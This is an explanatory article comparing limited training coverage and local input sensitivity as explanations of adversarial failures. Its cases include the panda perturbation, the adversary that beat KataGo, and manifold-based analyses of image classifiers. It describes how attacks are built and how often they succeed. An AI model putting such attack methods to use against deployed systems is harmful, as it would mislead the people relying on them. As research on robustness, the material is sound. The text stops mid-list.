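# Limited training coverage and local input sensitivity as explanations of adversarial failure

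## What are the two explanations?

An adversarial failure is a mistake that a trained machine-learning system makes on an input that a person or another program searched for in order to make it fail. Even systems that perform excellently on ordinary inputs have such failures. Researchers explain them in two main ways. The coverage explanation is that the system's training included almost no situations like the one in which it failed, so it never learned what to do there. The sensitivity explanation is that the system handles one input correctly but gives a wrong answer to another that barely differs from it.

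The best-known case comes from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, changing each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The change was invisible, but it made GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classify the panda as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces this result, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the panda as its stock illustration.

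*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a very different case, from the board game Go. The team trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In one closely analysed game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10. It kept a huge lead until move 189, when the opponent made the capture of a large group of KataGo's stones unavoidable. Before that, KataGo could have saved the group with a move that the team's Go expert thought a person with a few months' experience might have found. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best human players. Yet a novice on the research team beat the opponent, which ranked at about a novice's level on a public Go server.

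### How such systems learn

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of numbers and computes a score for each possible label. The scores depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses a large set of labeled pictures. For each picture, the training program compares the classifier's answer with the correct one, calculates which way to change each weight to bring the two closer, and changes it slightly. Developers then test the classifier on pictures they held back from training. These come from the same source as the training pictures, so a high test score is good evidence that the classifier works on natural images but weak evidence that it works on anything else.

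Natural images occupy a tiny fraction of the space of possible inputs. Choosing every pixel at random almost always produces static. Researchers picture the natural inputs as a thin curved sheet within that space and call it the data manifold. A classifier assigns a label to any input, whether or not it lies on the sheet. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure static to a network trained on handwritten digits, the network gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases.

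A game-playing agent usually learns from rewards rather than from a list of right answers. It plays, receives a reward when it wins, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning. In self-play, the agent's opponent is itself or one of its earlier versions. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains that self-play is appealing because both players are always at the same level, so the difficulty rises with the agent's skill. But the positions that come up depend on the agent's own habits, so it learns nothing from a kind of position that neither side ever plays toward, however many games it plays.

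KataGo combines self-play with tree search, which means looking ahead by simulating continuations before each move. A policy network proposes promising moves, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the program does not need to simulate every line to the end. Training adjusts the policy network to predict the moves that search selected and the value network to predict the results of the games. The number of simulations per move is called the number of visits. More visits make KataGo stronger, and Wang and colleagues estimated that it was already much better than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Search can correct a mistake in the networks' initial outputs. But it uses the same networks to choose which lines to follow and to evaluate the resulting positions, so an error they repeat along every line can remain even after many simulations.

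### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board.

An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of empty points, that a group encloses. The opponent cannot play on a one-point eye, because the new stone would have no liberties, unless that stone takes the surrounding group's last liberty and so captures it. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent can never fill both at once. Players call stones "dead" when they expect that the opponent can capture them, even if the stones are still on the board.

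A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules in the KataGo experiments remove only the stones that an algorithm can prove dead. All other stones count, and an empty region belongs to a colour only if no stone of the other colour borders it. A program that passes too early under these rules can lose a game that any human referee would award to it, and an earlier opponent that Wang and colleagues trained won this way.

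### Editing the input and acting in the world

In both kinds of attack, the victim is the trained system and the adversary is whatever chooses the inputs or moves. The victim stays fixed while the adversary searches for a way to make it fail.

A perturbation attack makes a small change directly to the victim's input, as in the panda case. Attackers often can't do this. A pedestrian cannot adjust single pixels in a self-driving car's camera image, but can change what the camera records by stepping off the kerb. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, therefore trained opponents whose policies, or rules for choosing actions, could affect a victim only through a shared environment. In one simulated game, a humanoid robot has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground and never stood up, yet won 86% of the time, compared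 with 47% for a normal blocker. The opponent that beat KataGo is also an adversarial policy, since it could only place stones or pass.

The method of an attack does not show why it works, so perturbation attacks cannot simply be matched with sensitivity and adversarial policies with coverage. An adversarial policy might steer the victim into an ordinary position where a slight change in the input would change its decision. A faint pattern added to a photograph might move the image off the data manifold, into a region that training did not cover.

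### Coverage: the victim never learned what to do there

Training coverage is the share of the situations a system could face for which its training data contained examples similar enough to learn from. The examples don't have to match a situation exactly. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so nearly every middle-game position is new to KataGo, yet it plays most of them superbly. Coverage fails only where the training data contained nothing similar enough to help, and it is hard to say what counts as similar.

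The limited-coverage explanation is older than modern deep learning. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a van using examples of a person driving. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau noted that a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of how to return there after drifting to one side, as it sometimes will when it steers the van itself. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 others, as though the van stood elsewhere on the road, and paired each with the steering that would correct the error. Passing cars caused similar trouble, because a four-minute training run contained few or none. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1992) blamed the erratic driving that could follow on a "lack of coverage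 in the training set".

Agents are especially vulnerable to limited training coverage because their mistakes affect their later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyze a learner that copies an expert. Suppose it errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits. If errors didn't change later situations, a run of T steps would contain about Tε mistakes. In the worst case the number grows as T²ε, because one mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it errs again and strays further. With one error per thousand steps and a run of 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to as many as 10. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states that the learner has no information about states it has never visited, so it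 can only act arbitrarily there.

That result allows no generalisation from one state to another, but neural networks do generalise, and only experiments can show how far. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by tracing the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. They then started it on a board with one line segment already filled in. The agent was, if anything, nearer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. Two details favour limited coverage as the explanation, although the drop could also be described as oversensitivity to a small change. First, nobody had searched for a harmful change. Second, more varied experience helped most among the training adjustments the team tried. Agents that began each training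 game with 50 random actions earned nearly twice the baseline's reward from the unfamiliar starts, while training for longer did slightly more harm than good.

If limited training coverage causes a failure, reproducing the failure should require little precision. Any way of getting the victim into the kind of situation that training neglected should produce it, and small changes to that situation should mostly leave the victim wrong. Training on a reasonably varied set of examples of that kind should also help with examples outside the set.

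### Sensitivity: the victim is right here and wrong next door

Local sensitivity is how much a system's output changes when its input changes slightly. It is a fault only when the correct output does not change. In Go, a single stone can take a group's last liberty and decide the game, so a program that rated all neighbouring positions alike would play badly. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda never makes it a photograph of a gibbon, so an image classifier should not change its label.

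Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network give a label they chose. In one set of examples, the network labelled a series of quite different pictures "ostrich" after such changes. These results overturned the natural assumption that a network that generalises to new photographs should also correctly label slightly altered versions of familiar ones.

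Their experiments on handwritten digits show how much the direction of a change to an image matters. Changes aimed at causing errors, averaging about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, made the networks misclassify every image. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits barely readable, yet the networks still classified about half of them correctly. One network that had classified its entire training set correctly got all of those images wrong after similar aimed changes, also averaging about 0.06.

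A calculation shows how tiny changes can do so much. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and give it 10,000 inputs. Every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and an adversary may raise or lower each input by 0.01. If it raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, every change pushes the output the same way:

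10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical movement is the square root of the number of inputs times the size of one contribution:

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

Suppose the model labels a picture "panda" whenever its output is above zero, and a certain picture scores 0.5. Random changes to the inputs leave the score near 0.49 or 0.51. Changes opposite in sign to the weights lower it to −0.5 and flip the label, even though no single input changes by more than it did under the random changes.

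Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form for a linear model with n inputs and weights that average m in size. If every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. This effect grows in proportion to n, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n, so the gap widens as pictures get larger. For a deep network, they calculated the slope of the training error with respect to each pixel and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increased the error. This one-step method worked so reliably that they took it as their main evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

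The linear explanation replaced a vaguer one from Szegedy and colleagues, who had suggested that adversarial inputs form rare pockets scattered densely through the space, as the rational numbers are among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that this analogy doesn't explain why training would produce so strange a function. The linear explanation does supply a mechanism, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above still shows that aligned changes can add up, but it doesn't establish how much of a deep network's sensitivity arises this way.

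If local input sensitivity causes adversarial failures, they should occur very close to inputs the model answers correctly, including training examples. Random changes of the same size should rarely cause errors, and another small change should often restore the correct answer.

### Why the cause matters for the repair

If coverage is the problem, the natural remedy is broader training. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a procedure that lets the learner act, asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, adds those answers to the training data, and repeats. Self-play agents might get broader coverage from more varied starting positions or opponents. If sensitivity is the problem, ordinary data may do little, and the better target is a smoother function, one whose output cannot change as much when the input changes slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues ended by calling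 for training methods that produce models whose behaviour is "more locally stable".

A wrong diagnosis could waste a great deal of effort. If a Go program misjudges a whole family of positions, making it less sensitive to small input changes would leave it still wrong about them. Collecting another million panda photographs might not stop a faint added pattern from making an image classifier label each panda a gibbon.

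Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, makes the two explanations harder to distinguish. It means further training on inputs or games that an adversary has produced. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, so choosing the added examples adversarially mattered far more than adding examples near the data. The researchers described the method both as minimising the worst error within a small neighbourhood of each picture, which makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes, and as obtaining labels for new points, which extends its training coverage. A drop in the error rate therefore does not by itself show whether sensitivity or limited coverage caused the failures.

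## Can they be told apart in principle?

Nearly every position in a serious game of Go is new, so the absence of a position from the training data cannot by itself explain a mistake there. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. More than half of the games had departed from all earlier ones before move 10, and 99% had by move 21. Two photographs of the same panda also almost never agree in every pixel. The coverage explanation therefore needs a measure of similarity that separates the new inputs a system should be able to handle from those its training did not cover.

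### Similar in what respect?

One natural test of whether a new picture is familiar is whether it lies in the convex hull of the training set, which contains every weighted average of the training pictures. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that almost every new example falls outside the hull when the data have many dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball, enclosing a typical new point takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d training examples, where d is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, this is about 10^13 examples. A picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 150,528 dimensions, and the training set held about a million pictures. Classifiers still label new ImageNet pictures well, so lying outside the hull is weak evidence that a classifier will fail.

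Whether a test picture falls inside the hull of the training set also depends on how one describes the picture. Balestriero and colleagues ran ImageNet pictures through a trained network, took the 512 numbers with which the network summarises each picture, and kept a random selection of them. With the same pictures and training set throughout, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull when 10 numbers were kept, 26% when 20 were kept, and only 1% when 30 were kept. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) instead measures how far pictures lie from the hull. Test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, lie outside it by about 27% of its diameter, which the paper describes as not very far.

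Measures of novelty in Go disagree just as much. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) draws on 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. Judged by the first two moves, hardly any game is new, because eight openings account for 90% of the games. The paper also uses edit distance, which counts the moves one must insert, delete or replace to turn one game's record into another's. By this measure, a game from 1916 and one from 2017 are fairly similar. A test for exact repetition would miss the resemblance, because the games diverge at move 4 and reach a later shared run of five moves at different points in play.

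Counting shared features alone cannot settle the question. With four positions, if every possible group of them stands for a feature that its members share, there are 16 features, and any two positions share exactly four. Every pair is therefore equally similar until someone decides which features matter.

For a Go program, an analyst could measure how similar two positions are by counting the stones that differ. This count is objective, but a single stone can decide whether a large group lives. Comparing the victim network's activations shows which positions the network treats alike, but a dangerous position will look ordinary if the network never learned to detect what makes it dangerous. People can also compare positions by their meaning in the game, for example by grouping those in which a big group is short of liberties. But they usually draw such categories after a failure, and they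 can make any failure look uncovered by choosing a narrow enough category, or covered by choosing a broad enough one.

### Where a lost game was lost

Some of the analysis needs no measure of similarity. Consider a game like Go, in which the players take turns, see everything and roll no dice. Let V(s) be the result the victim would get from position s if both sides played perfectly from there on. No move by the victim can raise V, because V already assumes the victim's best move. If a bad move lowers V, call the drop the victim's loss at that position. By the same reasoning, no move by the adversary can lower V, and a bad one raises it. Call that rise a gift. Losses and gifts are the only things that change V between the start of the game and the end, so

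starting value − actual result = sum of the victim's losses − sum of the adversary's gifts

A weak player can beat a strong one. In a hypothetical game that starts level, the victim gains 80 points from the adversary's weak moves and loses 5 through its own small inaccuracies. It then loses 150 points by letting a huge group die. It finishes 155 − 80 = 75 points behind, although it played better than the adversary on almost every move.

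Nobody can compute V for full-size Go, so researchers estimate it with a strong program. Shin and colleagues had KataGo simulate 10,000 patterns of play for each professional move, then compared the move's winning chances with those of KataGo's own choice. This method is least reliable when KataGo is the victim, because it will probably misjudge the same positions when evaluating as when playing.

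Averaged over many games, the equation becomes

average value lost = sum over positions of (how often the position occurs × the victim's loss there) − average gifts

The frequencies make up the visitation distribution, and the victim's average loss at each position is its per-state loss. A position here must include everything the victim takes as input, such as the last few moves. An adversary that can only place stones cannot alter the per-state losses, because the victim's policy does not change. It can only steer games towards positions where the victim's loss is high, while keeping the losses from its own moves small enough that it still gains overall. An adversary that can tamper with the victim's input can also make the victim choose a worse move in the same position.

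This division describes what the adversary did, but leaves open why the victim's loss was high at the positions it reached.

### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

Suppose that a type of position occurs in 0.05% of a program's training games, that the program makes a losing mistake in 90% of those, and that it never loses otherwise. The mistake then costs it

0.0005 × 0.9 = 0.00045

or 0.045% of its games. An adversary that reaches such a position in 97% of games wins

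0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873

or about 87% of them. The program is no worse at these positions than before. They have simply become 1,940 times as common.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault. Over 1,000 games against normal opponents, there is a 64% chance that the program would never lose because of it. Training for good average results also rewards removing it only slightly. By comparison, a flaw that can arise in a fifth of all games and loses 1% of those would lose 0.2% of games overall. Fixing that flaw would improve average results by more than four times as much as fixing this one.

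The failures of any strong program must be rare in its training games. If the program loses at most 1% of those games through fatal errors, and it makes such an error in 90% of the positions in some set, then that set can appear in at most 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%, of the games. This bound holds for any set, including a scattered one of ordinary positions with one unlucky change each. Failures will therefore be rare in training whichever explanation is correct. Their rarity supports the coverage explanation only if they fill a region that someone can describe without mentioning the errors.

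In game theory, a policy's exploitability is the gap between the result that perfect play would guarantee and the policy's average result against the opponent that does best against it. In the terms used above, it is the highest value that losses minus gifts can reach. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that an opponent facing an unchanging policy has an ordinary single-agent problem, so reinforcement learning can be used to search for a good reply. Training an adversarial policy is such a search, and it gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a better adversary may exist. Calculating the exact value would require searching the whole game tree, which is impossible in Go.

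A high exploitability score does not identify the cause of failure. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that one clever sequence of moves can beat and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also looking at how much training an adversary needs before it can win.

### What the training data would have to contain

The factor of 1,940 is what reinforcement learning theorists call a visitation ratio or density ratio. The ratio for a position and move is how often the pair occurs in the play of interest divided by how often it occurs in the data. The largest of these ratios is a coverage coefficient. It equals 1 if the data matches the play exactly and is infinite if the play reaches anything the data lacks.

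Theorists use such coefficients to work out when a learner can find a good strategy from fixed records, without playing more games. For a single agent, records that cover the best policy are enough. With two opponents, the goal is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, used two tiny games to prove that records of equilibrium play are not enough to find one. The first player chooses A or B and wants a high payoff, while the second chooses X or Y and wants a low one.

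| Choices | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, X | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| A, Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B, Y | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |
| B, X | 0 | 1 | No |

In game 1 the equilibrium is A against X. Switching to B would cut the first player's payoff to 0, and switching to Y would make the second player concede 0.5. The same kind of check shows that the equilibrium in game 2 is B against Y. The records contain both pairs, but both games produce identical records. Whether B is safe depends on the result of playing it against X, which nobody tried. More records of the same kind would therefore not distinguish the games. Whatever strategies a learner picks for the two players, their combined shortfall against best replies is at least 0.25 in one of the games.

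Records must therefore also cover deviations, meaning every strategy that either player might try against the other's equilibrium strategy. Cui and Du showed that no weaker condition suffices in general, and that their counterexample also works for turn-based games. When the condition holds, the data their method needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, so a coefficient of 1,940 requires 1,940 times as much data as a coefficient of 1. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) still treats this condition as the minimum in the worst case. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that the condition is circular in practice, because one must already know the equilibrium to check whether the data is good enough to find it.

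The theorem is relevant to self-play because games between two strong copies of one program contain few deviations. Training cannot cover every possible deviation in Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a typical position offers around 250 moves. If one side deviates freely for ten moves and the other has a fixed answer to each, there are 250^10, or about 10^24, possible sequences.

But the theorem does not prove that self-play must leave a program exploitable. Self-play keeps generating new games, and these include odd positions because early versions play badly and moves are chosen partly at random. A version that finds a winning deviation by chance will also tend to repeat it, which adds it to the data. Cui and Du's argument treats each entry in the table as unrelated to the rest, whereas a neural network may correctly guess a missing entry from similar ones. Finally, their result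 concerns guarantees that hold for every game, so it shows that a gap in the data can lead to failure in some game, but not that it must do so in Go.

In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) tested self-play in games whose important positions are hard to reach. They modified two small card games, Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, so that players had to walk across a grid to a particular square before each choice, with just enough time to get there. Ordinary self-play reached low exploitability without the walking, but it learned nothing useful in Goofspiel with the longest walks. Starting the training games from recorded mid-game states let the agents keep improving. The recorded players had picked their cards at random, so the benefit came from the states themselves rather than from copying a good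 strategy. In a third game, which the team designed to expose a drawback of this method, starting every training game from a recorded state gave one player false beliefs about hidden information and left the agents exploitable.

### Changing what the victim sees

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, modelled the other kind of attack, in which the adversary alters the victim's input. They call the model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the adversary shows the victim a state from an allowed set B(s) in place of the true state s. This set is usually a small neighbourhood of s, such as the error range of a sensor. The victim chooses its action based on the state it is shown, but the action takes effect in the true state. In their illustration, a car plans its route from a slightly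 wrong GPS position and crashes into a wall. They contrast this with a two-player game, where both sides see the true state and the opponent's moves can change it.

Their main guarantee limits the damage by how much the agent's behaviour changes within the allowed set. It uses the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. For an agent with a given policy,

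value lost to the worst adversary ≤ α × largest distance between the agent's action probabilities at s and at any state in B(s)

where the largest distance is taken over all states s, and

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × size of the largest reward

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Value lost" means how much worse the agent does under attack than it would with accurate observations, not how far it falls short of perfect play.

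The guarantee is useful only for very stable policies. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 182. If the action probabilities never shift by more than 0.01, the agent loses at most 1.82, out of a maximum possible return of 10. If they can shift by more than about 0.11, the limit exceeds 20, the largest loss possible, so the guarantee rules out no possible loss. With γ = 0.99, this happens at a shift of about 0.01. A large shift also does not prove that an agent is fragile, since the agent may be switching between two equally good actions.

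The formula does show one clear difference between the two explanations. If a program plays the same losing move throughout B(s), its action probabilities don't change there, so altering its input within B(s) does no further harm. An adversary that steers the game to s will still win.

Zhang and colleagues' toy example, a world with three states, shows the opposite extreme. The best ordinary policy makes no mistakes when it sees the states correctly, but it gets no reward once an adversary misreports them. An agent that acts at random is unaffected by the misreporting.

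Over a longer run, the two kinds of damage mix, because one wrong action caused by an altered input can take the agent to a true state it rarely reached in training.

### Where the distinction is sharp and where it is not

The distinction is clear-cut in two respects. An analyst who can see the whole attack can always tell whether the adversary changed the true state or only the victim's view of it. For a given state and a specified neighbourhood around it, there is also a definite answer to whether the victim is right at that state but wrong nearby, or wrong throughout.

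Whether a situation is too rare in training is a matter of degree. In the example above, 0.05% of ten million training games would be 5,000 games, which might be plenty if the right answer resembles what works elsewhere on the board but far too few if it contradicts what works elsewhere. The size of the region in which a victim fails also varies continuously, from a single altered picture to a whole family of positions.

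Other cases depend on how similarity is measured. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) uses a definition of coverage that takes its measure of similarity from the learner, so nobody has to choose the important features by hand. It compares how much two functions that the learner could have fitted can disagree on a new input with how much they disagree on the training data. The data covers the new input, however odd it looks, if functions that agree on the data must also agree on that input.

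But under this definition, sensitivity can count as a coverage problem. Suppose every training input has the form (x, 0), and compare the functions x and x + 100y. They agree on all the training data, but at (x, 0.01), only 0.01 away from a training input, they differ by 1. A learner that happens to fit the second function is highly sensitive to small changes in y because y never varied in its training data. Some theorists explain perturbation attacks on image classifiers in the same way, by pointing to directions in which image data does not vary.

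The same ambiguity can arise in Go. Suppose a program plays one position correctly, but adding a single stone makes it choose a losing move even though the right move has not changed. Because the positions differ by only one stone, the failure counts as local sensitivity. But if the extra stone closes a group into a ring, and the training games contained few rings, the program has also had little training on that type of position. Both descriptions are accurate. To test which one explains the failure, one would have to keep the ring and rearrange stones elsewhere without changing the right move. If the program fails on nearly all the resulting positions, its trouble is with rings, but if it fails on only a few, a shortage of rings in training cannot be the whole explanation.

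## Are perturbation attacks on image classifiers a failure of coverage?

The attack on the panda photograph is the standard example of local sensitivity. But no camera would produce the faint pattern the attacker adds, so the altered picture may lie off the data manifold, where the training set contained nothing. Researchers call such a picture an off-manifold adversarial example. An on-manifold adversarial example could have occurred naturally, such as the same panda seen from a slightly different angle.

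Evidence since 2018 only partly supports limited coverage as an explanation of adversarial attacks. Limited coverage provably causes some of the sensitivity of very simple networks, but adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold, and other causes contribute. Limited coverage would be a reasonable diagnosis if attacks worked only by moving images off the manifold. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, concluded from this view that a network trained to be uncertain wherever it has no data should be able to flag attacked images.

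### Do attacks leave the manifold?

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural photographs lies. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided this problem in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* by using images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Since they knew how the program drew each letter, they could search for the image it could produce that was closest to an attacked one. This was almost always the original image. The attack had therefore moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold, just as a point above a table is closest to the spot directly beneath it. They found the same result for handwritten characters, whose manifold they could only approximate.

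The team also attacked along the manifold, by changing the settings used to generate an image rather than changing its pixels directly. This also produced misclassified images, but they were much harder to find. The changes in the pixel attacks looked like noise, while those in the on-manifold attacks were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

The nearly right angle between adversarial changes and the image manifold is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to a manifold with far fewer dimensions. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, measured the angle for CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 dimensions. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, to approximate the manifold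 in 128 dimensions. A random change would make an angle of about 78° with this manifold, and the adversarial changes made an angle of about 80°. Adversarial changes were slightly closer to parallel with the manifold than random ones would be on ImageNet, and considerably closer on handwritten digits.

Attacks confined to the manifold needed perturbations 3.6 to 6.2 times as large as unrestricted attacks to change the label, while attacks confined to perpendicular directions needed perturbations at most 3% larger. CIFAR-10 has 23 perpendicular directions for every direction along the manifold, and an attacker can combine them all. If the classifier were equally sensitive in every direction, an on-manifold attack on CIFAR-10 would need a perturbation about 4.9 times as large as an unrestricted one. The measured ratio was 6.2. For ImageNet, the expected ratio is 6.5 and the measured ratio was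 5.7. Most of the advantage of leaving the manifold therefore comes from the number of directions available.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared two attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. One attack could change pictures only along the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures vary most, and the other only along the 500 in which they vary least. The first was slightly more damaging, cutting the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 12%, while the second cut it to 22%.

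A good classifier should ignore changes that carry no information about the label, but these classifiers are about as sensitive to them as to changes that matter. These results still leave that sensitivity for the coverage explanation to account for.

### A boundary that hugs the data

Shamir and colleagues explain this with the dimpled manifold model. Imagine a flat sheet floating halfway up a box, with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered across it. In their model, the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes, lies almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole. One might instead expect the boundary to cut through the sheet like a vertical wall.

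Training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, well above or below the sheet in some places, with many pictures on the wrong side. Correcting these errors first pulls the boundary towards the sheet, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary around groups of pictures with the same label. If the classifier's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, even very shallow dimples are enough to classify the training pictures correctly. An attacker then needs to move a picture of a cat only a tiny distance down to cross the boundary. The change looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the direction in which real pictures of guacamole lie.

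The researchers observed both phases in artificial datasets with two or three dimensions. For a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test pictures to the boundary. This distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling, as the model predicts, but it does not reveal the boundary's shape. If the boundary lay flat against the manifold, attacks should be clearly more perpendicular to the manifold than random changes are, and the measured angles show little evidence of that.

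### Weights that training never changes

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that a simple network can be sensitive to changes in directions that its training data doesn't use. For example, if the last pixel is zero in every training picture, changing that pixel moves the picture in an unused direction. The network has one layer of hidden neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

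1. Before training, the program gives every weight a random value, including each neuron's weight on the last pixel.
2. For each training picture, it corrects a weight by an amount proportional to the input which that weight multiplies.
3. The last pixel is always zero, so the correction to its weight is always zero.
4. After training, this weight still has its random starting value. Ordinary test pictures do not expose it, because their last pixel is zero too.
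5. An attacker changes the last pixel, and the leftover weight changes the output.

The same happens for any combination of pixels that never varies in the data. One leftover weight does little harm, but an attacker can use all the unused directions together. If the network has d inputs, the data leaves ℓ directions unused, and a fraction a of the hidden neurons is active for a given picture, then with very high probability

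slope of the output perpendicular to the data ≥ √(a × ℓ/d × ½)

With 784 inputs, data that varies in only 32 directions, and half the neurons active, the slope is at least √(0.5 × 752/784 × 0.5), or about 0.49. If that slope continued, moving the picture a distance of about 2 would change the output by 1. That distance is small compared with the length of a picture whose pixel values are all about 1 in size, which is √784, or 28.

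A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the label will flip. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem: a small change along a single direction, forwards or backwards, can flip the label of any picture in the data's subspace. But the proof requires far more unused directions than hidden neurons. A network with 784 inputs and ten hidden neurons would need more than 3,200 unused directions, which is impossible because its input space has only 784 dimensions. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) strengthened the argument by proving that, for similar data, two-layer networks stay almost linear in the unused directions over the distance an attack travels.

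The mechanism predicts that smaller starting weights should protect a network against attacks that leave the data's subspace, but not against attacks within it. Other explanations do not obviously predict this. Melamed and colleagues tested it by training three-layer networks on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. As they made the first layer's starting weights smaller, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the subspace needed larger changes to the input to succeed, while the change needed within the subspace stayed about the same. Because the training data was the same throughout, this is good evidence that leftover weights caused part of the sensitivity.

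Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction. On CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variation, and the remaining 5% is spread over the other 2,856. Weights on those 2,856 directions receive only small corrections during training. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) analyses this case with the example of telling birds from insects. Some insects have larger wings than the smallest birds, so wing size cannot separate the two groups completely, but the presence of a beak can. If the beak corresponds to a direction in which the data varies little, coverage of that direction is thin but not absent. The classifier then learns to use the beak only slowly, and training leaves the boundary too close to the data.

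### Patterns that help on clean pictures

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation that does not depend on gaps in the data. They defined a feature as any number computed from a picture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small change to the picture can destroy or reverse that correlation. A faint texture might help identify dogs even though nobody can see it. Training that rewards only accuracy does not favor ears over this texture. An attacker who changes the texture exploits something the classifier learned correctly from plentiful examples.

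Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a target label, say "cat". In one version the target was random. In another a fixed rule assigned the same target to every dog.
2. Change the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
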